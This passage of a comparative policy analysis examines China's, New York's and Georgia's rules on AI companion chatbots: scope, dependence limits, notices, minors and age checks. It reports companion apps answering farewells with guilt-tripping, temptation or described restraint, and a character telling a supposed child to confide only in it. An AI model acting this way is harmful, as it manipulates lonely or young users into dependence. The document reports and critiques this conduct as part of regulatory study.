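These are real exemptions, unlike the Chinese list. A research tool that meets the design-and-marketing condition stays exempt even if a user starts confiding in it. There is no exclusion for games or education.

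### Georgia's conditional exclusions

Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) repeats New York's three tests almost word for word. Most of the difference lies in its seven exclusions:

- systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes
- tools designed and marketed primarily for software development, research, technical assistance or enterprise productivity
- customer-service chatbots that either do not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or are not designed to elicit emotional attachment
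- stand-alone speakers and voice assistants that are designed neither to sustain such a relationship nor to elicit such attachment
- narrow educational tools designed solely for specific curriculum goals and not for open-ended companionship
- video-game characters and chatbots that keep to the subject of the game and are not capable of open-ended companionship or of discussing self-harm, suicide or sexually explicit conduct
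- features of games, films, television programmes and theme parks that reply only about that work or venue and do not discuss mental health, self-harm or material harmful to minors

The customer-service exclusion is broad because the word "either" means a chatbot has to meet only one of the two conditions. A shop's chatbot could remember a customer for years and still be exempt, as long as it wasn't designed to make the customer attached to it. A smart speaker has to meet both conditions to be exempt.

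The law firm Sheppard Mullin's summary, *Georgia Joins Other States In Regulating AI Companions* (2026), suggests that every exclusion applies only where there is no attachment, companionship or lasting relationship. Georgia's statute excludes internal business systems without that condition.

The two exclusions for games overlap, but one requires that the character be unable to discuss suicide, while the other requires only that it not do so. A studio that builds its characters on a large language model will find it very hard to prove that they are unable to, because a determined player can often steer such a model off its subject.

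The state senate passed an earlier version of the bill that regulated "conversational AI services" instead of AI companion chatbots. The final act never defines the old term but keeps it in one clause, which protects the developer of a "conversational AI service" from liability when a separate operator offers it to the public. The clause clarifies the liability of companies that supply models to others, which China's final Measures do not. The December draft of the Measures defined a provider as any organisation or individual using AI to provide humanlike services, but the final version dropped that definition.

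### Five products under the three definitions

The differences are easier to see with particular products. Take five invented ones:

- A shop's service bot answers questions about orders and remembers earlier complaints.
- A companion app has a persona and a memory, and often messages first to ask how its user is feeling.
- A general assistant remembers past conversations and will talk about anything.
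- A character in a role-playing game remembers the player's choices but talks only about the game, and cannot do otherwise.
- A tutor sold for mathematics homework has become a lonely pupil's confidant. It remembers what he tells it about trouble at home and asks him about it.

The answers below rest on the wording of the definitions. Georgia's column applies from July 2027.

| Product | China | New York | Georgia |
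|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's service bot | Outside: no continuing emotional interaction | Outside: solely for customer service | Outside: not designed to elicit attachment |
| Dedicated companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant with memory | **Unclear**: emotional for some users only | **Unclear**: depends on its questions, design and marketing | **Unclear**: same reasons as New York |
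| Game character | **Unclear**: no exclusion for games | Probably outside: no dialogue about the player's own life | Outside: keeps to the game |
| Study tutor turned confidant | Probably covered: the interaction has become emotional and continuing | **Unclear**: no exclusion for education, but nobody may have designed it as a companion | **Unclear**: the education exclusion depends on design |

General assistants are the most important unclear case because they have the most users. Most people use them for work or to answer questions, and the Chinese rules do not cover those uses. But an assistant may well offer continuing emotional interaction to someone who talks to it about her marriage every night. The Measures do not specify whether to judge the service as a whole or each relationship separately. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-written personas from their assistants in July 2026,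 evidently not wanting to depend on a narrow reading of the rules.

One way out would be to regulate a type of behaviour wherever it occurs, so that the duties begin when a dialogue becomes emotional. Singer and Sheehan thought the CAC might do this through a technical standard, and they describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who belongs to the standards group TC260. Hong's test has three criteria:

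- The system is actively recognising the user's emotions.
- The results affect what it says.
- It shows a "structured empathetic style".

Meeting any two would make the dialogue an emotional interaction. Hong wrote this test for the draft, so it does not measure continuity. An assistant that detects distress and responds more carefully already meets the first two criteria, so a company could bring its product under the rules by adding a safety feature. A standard based on this test would need to allow for this.

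In the two American states, whether the law covers a general assistant depends partly on how the company markets it. A company that advertises a research tool has a better claim to an exclusion than one that advertises a friend. *Georgia AI chatbot bill heads to governor*, an article on the news site crypto.news, stressed that Georgia's bill lacked the usual exemption for chatbots embedded in a broader service, which would have shielded Meta and Google. The final act also lacks this exemption, but that matters less than the article suggests, because the law would apply to those companies' chatbots only if they met all three tests.

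China's Measures have no exclusion for games, so it is unclear which game characters they cover. A merchant who remembers the player's last purchase is not a companion, but a love interest in a dating game who regularly comforts the player may provide continuing emotional companionship, even if their conversations stay within the plot. New York's definition would probably not cover the love interest unless the character also talked about the player's own life.

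Whether the tutor is covered depends on what the service involves under the Chinese definition, and on how it was designed under the American ones. Under the American laws, its operator could argue that it designed a mathematics tool and that the pupil turned it into something else. That argument is weaker if the operator gave the tutor a long memory and programmed it to ask about feelings, and weaker still if the operator noticed how the pupil was using it and left those functions on. Georgia's education exclusion would not help much in that case, since it covers only narrow tools designed solely for curriculum goals. Even without the exclusion, the tutor would be covered only if it met the three tests.

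### Objections to vagueness, and the risk of evasion

In *SB 540* (2026), a letter of 2 April, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Georgia's governor to veto the bill, which he later signed. The group objected to the bill's definition, calling phrases such as "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" open-ended and subjective. It asked whether the bill would apply to customer-service chatbots, productivity tools with a conversational interface, or wellness apps that respond to users' goals and progress. It also raised constitutional objections.

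Two of those examples are weak because the act largely excludes customer-service and productivity tools. The phrase the association quotes also looks less open-ended when read with the three tests that follow it. The wellness app is a better example. It may remember a user's goals, ask each morning how she feels about them and keep up a conversation about her weight or sleep. All of that fits the three tests, and none of the seven exclusions is written for such an app. Whether the act covers it then depends only on whether its maker designed it to simulate a human relationship, and the association's complaint has some merit on that point.

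董 and 汪 make a similar criticism of China's Article 2. They find "emotional interaction" highly abstract, and worry that regulators will treat functional exchanges, such as a government helpline or a lesson in an educational app, as emotional ones. That would raise companies' costs and draw officials away from the services most likely to create dependence. They propose looking for four signs:

- The interaction continues over many rounds, beyond a single task.
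- The system adapts its responses to a particular user's history or preferences.
- Its responses extend to comforting the user or maintaining a relationship.
- Its main purpose is to build something like a human relationship, and not to complete a task.

A service need not show all four. Unlike Hong, 董 and 汪 see no need for a complex technical breakdown of the interaction.

They also propose a redraft of Article 2 that would cover services whose main function or feature is to establish, maintain or strengthen a continuing emotional relationship. It would list typical cases, including AI pets, virtual idols, non-medical emotional support and simulated relatives, teachers or colleagues. It would exclude functional services, research systems closed to the public, and game features that keep to the game and avoid high-risk subjects such as self-harm. This would settle whether the rules cover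 virtual pets and most game characters, an improvement for the companies that make them.

However, a precise, narrow definition is easier for companies to avoid. New York's law covers only systems that meet all three tests, so an operator could escape its duties by stopping its companion from asking unprompted emotional questions, even if users still confided every night in a persona that remembered everything. The same change would work in Georgia. Operators might hesitate to make it, since a companion that never asks how its user feels is probably less appealing.

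Hong's test is harder to avoid because a service needs to meet only two of its three criteria. 董 and 汪 want to prevent both gaps and overreach, and their flexible list of signs serves that aim better than their redraft does. Under the redraft, a company whose general assistant also provides companionship could argue that companionship is neither the assistant's main function nor its main feature. The Raine case concerned a general assistant of this kind. China's present wording is harder for such a company to avoid, but it leaves the company unsure before launch whether the rules apply.

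### Providers abroad

Law firms disagree about whether the Chinese rules apply to a company that serves users in China from abroad. 贾 and 龙 noted that the draft did not limit providers to Chinese companies, and that its wording could cover services offered from abroad to people in China. *China's draft framework for emotionally interactive AI*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, described the same draft as applying to organisations and individuals in mainland China. Latham & Watkins, writing about the final text, think the Measures are unlikely to reach offshore providers, noting that the 2023 generative AI measures expressly apply to foreign providers while the 2026 Measures do not mention them.

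Both versions refer to services for the public within China, so a change in the text does not explain the disagreement. That wording specifies where the users are but not where the provider is, which on its own favours 贾 and 龙's reading. But Article 22 requires a provider to send its safety assessment to the provincial CAC office where it is located, and a company with no presence in China has no such office. This and the omission that Latham & Watkins mention make the firm's reading somewhat more likely.

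A foreign company that wants to list its app in a Chinese app store may have to comply anyway, because the app-store checks in Article 25 have no exception for foreign developers.

Geopolitechs read the draft of the 2026 Measures as leaving out products aimed at overseas users, and the final text still refers only to the public in China. MiniMax's Xingye therefore comes under the Measures, while Talkie, its global version, does not. The American definitions depend on the user's location. New York's law protects people who use a companion for personal purposes within the state, so being based in Shanghai doesn't exempt MiniMax if Talkie has users there. The law's definition of an operator also includes a firm's affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. Georgia's law applies to anyone who owns, controls or develops a companion chatbot and makes it available to users in the state.

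## Limits on emotional dependence

The 2026 Measures limit how far providers may go in making users attached to a covered companion. These limits apply to users of all ages, whereas those in New York and Georgia apply almost entirely to children. The Chinese limits are in five provisions: Article 8(5) on excessive catering to users, Article 8(6) on emotional manipulation, Article 10 on design goals, Article 18 on notices, and Article 19 on leaving.

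### What the five provisions ask of designers

Article 8(5) forbids providers to cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. City-Yuwa's translation presents these as a single chain, in which excessive catering leads to dependence and then to damaged relationships. Just Security's translation puts an "or" before the damage to relationships, which would make inducing dependence a violation by itself. The difference matters most for the loneliest users. If officials have to show damage to real relationships, the rule would do little for someone who had no friends before installing the app. Just Security's reading serves the rule's purpose better, but City-Yuwa's seems closer to the wording.

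To comply, a designer would have to make the companion less agreeable. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, cites research that traces flattery in chatbots to training on what users prefer. If people reward a model for answers they like, it learns to agree with them, so rewriting the persona may not be enough, and the designer may have to start by changing the training. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends avoiding personas that are "always warm, never critical", because users may lose their tolerance for the friction in healthy relationships.

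Article 8(6) forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful rights and interests. 段 and colleagues give improper sales pressure and investment advice as examples. A companion that acts upset until its user buys it a virtual dress would be a clear case, so designers cannot use the persona's displays of emotion to sell things. It is less clear whether the clause covers a companion that persuades a user to stay up until three in the morning, since officials would have to treat lost sleep as harm to a lawful interest.

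Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction or dependence. Providers must also be able to warn users about excessive dependence, guide them on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. The ban on goals bears directly on the metrics a product team tries to raise. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists the choice of performance indicators among the company decisions that could determine whether a companion is beneficial. But a company can pursue longer sessions and claim that dependence was never the goal. Article 10 doesn't specify what would disprove that claim, though internal targets would be the obvious evidence.

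Article 18 contains three different notices:

- Providers must make clear to every user that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. The article sets no wording and no interval.
- When a provider finds that a user is tending towards excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind that user that the content comes from an AI, with a pop-up or something equally prominent.
- Each time anyone uses the service for more than two hours without a break, the provider must prompt them to watch the time.

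Latham & Watkins' summary ties the two-hour prompt to users who show signs of dependence. The full text has no such condition, and Just Security also reads the prompt as applying regardless of age. A designer can provide the first notice with a line on the screen and the third with a timer. The second requires a system that monitors users' conversations or habits for signs of dependence, and someone has to decide what those signs are.

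Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit. When a user asks to leave, by closing a window, speaking a command or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and must not continue the conversation to keep the user there. The exit command therefore has to override the persona. It is unclear whether an ordinary "goodnight" counts as a request to leave. It probably should, because a companion has its best chance to plead with a user who says goodbye in ordinary words, and a rule limited to fixed commands would not cover those goodbyes.

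*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that the companion could leave first, to do something else or see someone else, so that the user feels less guilty about leaving. This may well work, but it fits poorly with a notice reminding the user that the companion is not a person, because it implies that the companion has a life outside the conversation.

### Dependence without a definition

The Measures do not define how dependence differs from fondness or habit. A woman who talks to a companion for an hour each night and sees her friends at weekends is presumably fond of it. If she starts cancelling on her friends, most people would call that dependence, but the provider sees only what she says in the chat and how long she spends there.

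According to Just Security, the safety assessment does not score emotional dependence separately and captures it only indirectly, for example through data on time spent. Providers are therefore likely to rely on hours of use to measure dependence. This is a poor measure, because someone writing a novel through role-play can spend five hours a day with a character without needing it, while another user may be unable to sleep without a twenty-minute chat.

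In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured emotional dependence by how distressed people felt when separated from a chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. They separately measured problematic use, which they defined as excessive and compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. A regulator could build a better definition on these two measures. To apply it, providers would need to ask users questions or guess the answers from their messages.

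Another approach is to test the chatbot's behaviour instead of assessing the user's state of mind. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour, sorts a chatbot's replies into categories. Some come close to the wording of Article 8(5): agreeing with a user even against accepted norms, presenting the chatbot as better than human company, and trying to keep the user engaged after answering the question. Others cover the opposite behaviour, such as referring the user to a human or resisting attempts to treat the chatbot as a person. A standard could limit how often a chatbot gives the first kind of reply, and a company could run the test before launch. But the test would judge replies one at a time, and dependence may build up over months of replies that each look harmless.

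Chinese scholars see the same gap. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the Fudan researcher Xin Yanyan describes how the attachment forms. A set persona, stored memories and training on feedback keep the character consistent, and users who meet no friction confide more and more. Xin wants to turn the principles into auditable product-design terms and to set a clear limit on how far platforms may intervene in users' lives.

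董 and 汪 criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to classify vulnerable people, and would also consider mental condition. That makes sense for emotional dependence, since an isolated 35-year-old can presumably become dependent as easily as a teenager. But companies would then hold even more sensitive information about the people least able to protect themselves.

### The American notices

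The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users of any age, clearly and conspicuously, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. It requires this notice at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

An earlier New York State Senate bill would have gone further by prescribing the wording of the notice, which had to be in bold capitals of at least sixteen points if written. The wording included a statement that the companion was "unable to feel human emotion", which the enacted version dropped. That statement was arguably more useful than telling users that the companion is not human, because they rarely think a human is typing but may well believe that the character cares about them.

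Georgia's notice resembles New York's. Under the state's act, which applies from July 2027, operators must tell users at the start of each session, and at least every three hours after that, that they are dealing with a chatbot, not a person. The interval falls to one hour if the operator knows or reasonably should have known that the user is a minor, or markets the chatbot to minors.

Georgia also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from making statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to a human, including claims to be human or sentient and denials of the notice. This rule protects only users whom the operator knows, or should have known, to be minors. An earlier version, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 540 (SUB)*, protected all users.

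The change leaves a gap for adults. An app may display a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, and a minute later its character may tell her to ignore the notice because he is real. Georgia's rule on such claims doesn't protect her, and New York has no such rule. A lawyer could still argue that a notice is not "clear" if the product immediately contradicts it. China's Article 18 supports that argument more strongly because it requires effective measures to make users aware that they are dealing with an AI, and a persona that denies being one makes those measures less effective.

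### Whether either state protects adults from manipulation

Neither state has a general limit on emotional manipulation of adults. New York's companion article, reproduced in full in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires operators only to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and to give the notice. It does not address flattery, guilt or pressure to stay.

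Georgia's law regulates how chatbots behave, but mainly toward minors. Sheppard Mullin wrote in May that these rules make it more demanding than other states' laws. The act restricts excessive praise, prompts to come back for comfort, and simulated guilt or loneliness when a user tries to leave, but operators may generally use all of these on adults. If a company markets its chatbot to minors, however, the ban on simulated guilt covers users of any age. The act also bars operators from deliberately having a chatbot claim a licence to give mental health care that the operator lacks, whatever the user's age.

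A New York law for minors will also indirectly protect some adults. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, bars "unsafe AI companion features" for minors from 1 January 2027. These include flattery, emotional appeals and unprompted questions about feelings. An operator may offer them only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. Adults who refuse the age check should therefore get the restricted version too, but those who pass it lose the protection.

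General consumer law may fill part of the gap. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. Even without a companion-chatbot statute, a court could decide that manipulating a lonely adult is an unfair practice, but courts would rule case by case, after the harm had occurred.

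*价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin's comparison of China's draft with the New York and California laws, attributes the difference to how each side sees the user. In Xin's account, American law treats the relationship as the user's choice and the consequences as the user's responsibility, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats people in such relationships as vulnerable and tries to build values into the design. This account seems right for adults, but Georgia and New York have since moved a good way towards the Chinese view on minors.

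### A seven-hour conversation

Suppose someone opens a companion app at 3 pm and talks to it without a break until 10 pm. The persona is a friend, because China bars virtual partners and relatives for minors. The table shows what the user sees if the provider does only what the law requires and, for the 15-year-old, knows the user's age.

| Law | Adult | 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI notice at a time the provider chooses; prompts to watch the time just after 5, 7 and 9 pm | The same, plus periodic reality reminders and any time limit set in minor mode |
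| New York | "Not a human" notices at 3, 6 and 9 pm | The same three notices; from January 2027, very few companion features |
| Georgia, from July 2027 | "Not a natural person" notices at 3, 6 and 9 pm | The same notice at 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 pm |

The adult sees three timed messages in each place, but the American ones are reminders that the user is talking to an AI, while the Chinese ones are about how long the user has been chatting. In China, a reminder that the content comes from an AI may also appear at any time if the provider decides that the user shows signs of dependence. Seven hours of continuous use might be such a sign, though the Measures don't define it as one.

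The rules differ more for the teenager. In China, the session might end early because minor mode has to offer time limits, but Article 14 doesn't specify how many hours. In Georgia, the operator has to interrupt seven times. New York's new law keeps the existing notices and, from January, restricts what the app may say to a known minor. The app may not flatter them, suggest that it has a personal relationship with them, or use personal details learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. At 10 pm it may still use what the teenager said at 3 pm, but it may not do so the next day.

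The results are quite different if the same seven hours are split into four sittings of an hour and 45 minutes, with a proper break after each. The Chinese timer never reaches two hours, so no time prompt appears. New York requires one notice for the whole day. In Georgia, the adult sees four notices, one at the start of each sitting, and the 15-year-old sees eight. None of the three laws specifies how long a break must be before a new interaction begins, so a company that wanted fewer interruptions could treat a five-minute silence as the end of a session under the Chinese rule.

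### Goodbyes

The best evidence that these rules address a real problem concerns what happens when users end a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 percent. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded 50 percent among the most engaged users.

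They then tested the six most downloaded companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and MiniMax's Talkie. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion and said goodbye. The companions answered 37 percent of 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others tempted the user to stay with a secret or a selfie, or described physically holding the user back. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although the user was simulated and only the apps' replies were real.

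In controlled chats with a nationally representative sample of 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye, measured by time, messages and words, by up to fourteen times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The last experiment also found a risk for companies, as participants who met these tactics felt more manipulated and were more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

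Fourteen is the largest effect, not the average. The experiments measured behavior only in the minutes after a goodbye, and sending a few extra messages is very different from being dependent. They don't show that someone who gets these replies every night for a year grows lonelier or more attached.

Even so, the study supports Article 19 well. The American argument for leaving adults alone is that they can choose for themselves, but these tactics work on people who have already chosen to leave. A rule against them doesn't stop anyone who wants to keep talking. It is also easy to check, since an inspector can say goodbye to an app a few hundred times and count how often it uses the tactics, much as the researchers did. However, most conversations in the study's data ended without a farewell, so the rule would apply to only a minority of them, though often with the heaviest users. Talkie's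 users don't benefit from the rule, since the Measures don't cover that app.

### Time spent with a chatbot

The two-hour prompt is based on the assumption that long use does harm. In a randomised trial relevant to this assumption, Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults, with an average age of about 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person one of three forms of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open).

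People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 0.03 on a scale of 1 to 4 for loneliness. All of these results are adjusted for participants' starting scores.

These results are weak support for a timer, however. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier for some other reason may simply have talked more. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, far below the two hours at which a Chinese provider must step in and the three hours in New York. If the harm the trial suggests is real, it begins long before either threshold.

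The randomised comparisons are more trustworthy. For the same amount of time spent, people who used the expressive voice were less dependent than those who used text (a coefficient of −0.11) and slightly less lonely, though these advantages faded with heavier use. The more humanlike voice was therefore not more harmful in itself, contrary to what one might expect from a law aimed at humanlike AI.

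Personal conversations, the kind people have with AI companions, left participants a little lonelier but less dependent than open-ended conversations did. Among heavy users, non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology, were associated with greater dependence. China's Measures would generally not apply to such conversations.

The trial has limits as evidence about companion apps. It used a general assistant, and 71.5 percent of participants had never tried a companion app. Those who had tried one ended up more dependent, which could mean that companion apps foster dependence or that people prone to it seek them out. Participants also reported very little dependence early on, averaging 1.45 on the five-point scale after the first week. A four-week trial of mostly contented adults provides little evidence about someone two years into a relationship with a character.

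### Do reminders help?

Assembly member Alex Bores explained the reasoning behind New York's notice in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025). He said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as a human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing feelings for it. This is a better argument than the claim by 段 and colleagues that disclosure markedly lowers dependence, because it doesn't assume that users are mistaken about anything, but it still depends on reminders actually interrupting those feelings.

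Some of the trial's findings fit the theory. Participants who felt that the chatbot shared their emotions, or who saw it as a friend, became more dependent on it, so a notice that weakened those impressions might also weaken dependence. But trust in the chatbot was more strongly linked with dependence (0.13, against 0.04 for each impression), and telling users that it isn't human gives them no particular reason to trust it less.

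By contrast, Fang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw more humanlike qualities in a chatbot, such as consciousness, often felt less lonely and had better social health. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) examines how such perceptions affect people's social lives and notes that many users of companions report good experiences. If the comfort depends partly on the illusion of a humanlike companion, a notice that breaks the illusion could reduce that comfort.

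This evidence is indirect because the studies relate people's existing impressions of a chatbot to how they were doing, and changing those impressions with a pop-up may not have the same effect. A proper test would randomly assign existing users of a companion app to receive hourly notices, three-hourly notices or none, and track their loneliness and dependence for several months. Without such results, Georgia's choice of hourly notices for minors and three-hourly notices for adults looks like a guess.

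The risk of harm also varies between users. For most, a reminder is at worst a nuisance, and they will probably stop reading it. It could hurt more if it interrupted someone describing something very painful. China's second notice needs the most care because it is meant for the users who seem most attached. Article 18 requires only a reminder that the companion is an AI, but a provider could also use the notice to suggest a person to call.

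### Comfort for lonely users

Companions also help people, and any limit on them has to be weighed against that benefit. De Freitas and colleagues build on their earlier work, in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. One of their data sets comes from a study in which 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Just Security cites separate research in which even brief exchanges with a chatbot eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. It also cites a JAMA study from June 2026 in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7 percent of those users had found the advice helpful, though they may have done so without getting better.

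In the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks across all groups, each with a coefficient of −0.02. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The drop in loneliness may reflect a small benefit from chatbot use, but the trial doesn't establish one.

In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user writes that joking with character chatbots makes it easier to get through each day, without any real connection forming. Another has come to depend on chatbots for emotional support and finds it harder to turn to friends, family or professionals, which is very close to what Article 8(5) describes. The first user's pastime is harmless, but a detector that counted hours of use might not tell the two apart.

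In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) defends these users, drawing on experience as a reporter who has tried AI relationships. (This is not the student named Zhang in the New York Times story.) Zhang describes a woman whose acquaintances called her melodramatic when she complained about her misfortunes, so that only the AI listened to her. Zhang wants policymakers to support people who seek comfort from AI, not just deal with misuse on the surface.

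Zhang also says that AI lovers appeal to people partly because they almost always agree. Article 8(5) directs designers to restrain this quality, so the rule may make companions less comforting as well as less addictive. How much less comforting depends on what people need from them. If people mainly need to feel heard, as De Freitas and colleagues' earlier work suggests, a companion can still listen and remember while sometimes disagreeing. If they need the agreement, Article 8(5) takes away part of what they came for.

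## Children, users in crisis and conversation data

The 2026 Measures limit attachment for users of every age, but Article 14 also bars providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual relative, a virtual partner or any similar "virtual intimate relationship", even with parental consent. Minors can still have an AI study companion.

This ban first appeared in the final text. The CAC's December draft would have let minors use any kind of emotional companion if a guardian explicitly agreed. The final version requires consent only for children under 14, and only for the services that remain legal. A 15-year-old therefore can't have a virtual boyfriend even with a guardian's consent, but can have a virtual friend without it. However, the Measures don't define "intimate relationship", so the ban might also cover a virtual friend.

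Article 14 also requires a minor mode, a restricted version of the service with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. An overview shows less than a transcript, so a teenager keeps some privacy. The draft also allowed guardians to have a child's chat history deleted, but the final text omits this.

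Providers choose the actual limits for minors. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026), a test of several apps the day after the Measures took effect, found that MiniMax's Xingye locks minors out from 10 pm to 6 am. Another app, Zhumengdao, allows them 40 minutes a day and caps their spending at 200 yuan (about $30) a month.

### Georgia's bans and New York's new law

The Georgia General Assembly's act requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating a romantic or sexual relationship with a minor. They must take the same measures against role-played romances between adults and minors, sexually explicit images, and remarks that sexually objectify the user or suggest sexual conduct. The chatbot also must not encourage a minor to keep secrets from a parent or teacher, or to rely on it alone for emotional support. These rules apply if the operator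 knows or should have known that the user is a minor, or markets the chatbot to minors. Georgia does not ban virtual relatives, so an AI mother that followed these rules would be legal there.

Parents have a smaller role in Georgia than in China. Georgia does not require a parent's consent for a child to use a companion. Operators must offer tools for managing screen time, privacy, notifications and safety settings, and for switching off features that simulate a relationship. They must offer these "to a minor or parent", which seems to let a company give the controls only to the minor.

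New York's 2025 provisions had no special rules for minors. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), the Assembly unanimously passed a bill to add them, and Governor Hochul signed it in October. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 9051-B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including flattery, emotional appeals, sexual content, encouragement of secrecy, and any suggestion that the chatbot is human or has a personal relationship with the user.

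New York's new law also covers far more products than its 2025 provisions, which apply only to systems that meet three tests. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. That definition fits ChatGPT and practically every other assistant, so New York's rules for minors now clearly cover general assistants. Customer-service bots and research tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other subjects, and the law has no exclusion for education or games.

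However, the bans now apply to much ordinary conversation. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear where normal responsiveness ends. If a pupil asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, "I prefer the second" is presumably a personal opinion, which the law bars, while "the second is clearer" may be allowed. A teacher persona is more likely to break the law, because the chatbot is not allowed to imply that it has a professional relationship with a minor or is an authority figure.

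| For users under 18 | China | Georgia, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner | Banned | Operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Banned |
| Virtual parent or sibling | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Virtual friend | Probably allowed, with parental consent under 14 | Allowed | Banned |
| Tools for parents | Alerts, overview of use, character blocks, spending limits | Screen time and settings, for the minor or the parent | None required |
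| Duty to establish age | Effective measures to identify minors | Only before sexually explicit features | Before any "unsafe" feature |

### How a company is supposed to find out a user's age

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a date of birth to checking an identity card. Article 14 of China's rules doesn't name a method. Once a provider identifies a user as a minor, it must switch them to minor mode or take other measures under national rules, and it must offer a way to appeal.

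Georgia requires operators to check a user's age only before the user reaches a feature that may produce sexually explicit content. Operators of companions without such features never have to check ages, but they can't ignore a user who mentions being in eighth grade. The method must be commercially reasonable and proportionate to the risk. Operators can estimate age, use account information or, where necessary, ask for proof of identity. An earlier floor amendment to the bill listed digital identity cards first among the methods. The final act forbids operators from selling the data or using it for any other purpose, and normally requires them to delete it within 24 hours.

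New York turns the question around. Operators must treat everyone as a possible minor until a check shows otherwise. The methods are to come from regulations under this law and an earlier one on addictive social-media feeds. Where those aren't in effect, the operator's method must meet three conditions:

- It must reasonably guard against evasion and keep as little data as possible.
- It may accept a user's own word only from someone who says they are a minor.
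- It must include a choice of checks, at least one of which either needs no government identity document or leaves the user anonymous to the operator.

The operator must delete the age data immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to keep them.

Some companies already estimate users' ages without these laws requiring it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced in August that ChatGPT automatically moves users to a teen version if its system estimates that they are under 18, or if they give an age from 13 to 17. Estimating age spares adults from showing an identity card, but the company has to base the estimate on something it observes about the person, and the estimate will sometimes be wrong.

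### Maoxiang's minor mode

Just before the Measures took effect, Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026) tested ten companion apps. All ten had a minor mode, but only two had any way to verify that a user was a minor. ByteDance's Maoxiang had no such check, and in its minor mode a character called 007 agreed to be the user's father and told the supposed child to confide only in him from then on.

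Two days later, Maoxiang's minor mode was much stricter. Beijing Daily's reporter found study characters on the home page, including an English tutor and a physics teacher, but couldn't chat with them; a message said the function was unavailable to minors. Just Security, citing a Beijing Daily investigation, writes that four such characters "remain", which makes them sound usable. They may have become usable later. 程's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), a Beijing News report from late August, describes an unnamed app, very likely Maoxiang, whose minor mode offered conversations with exactly these four types of character.

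The weak point was getting minors into that mode. In July a new user could start chatting on Maoxiang without an identity check. Under its privacy policy, updated on 15 July, the company "may" require age verification, according to Just Security. The app did check conversations for clues that a user was a minor. It warned of a possible minor when one user mentioned growing taller and being 170 cm, and again when a Beijing Daily reporter claimed to be 13, but users could close the warning and keep chatting.

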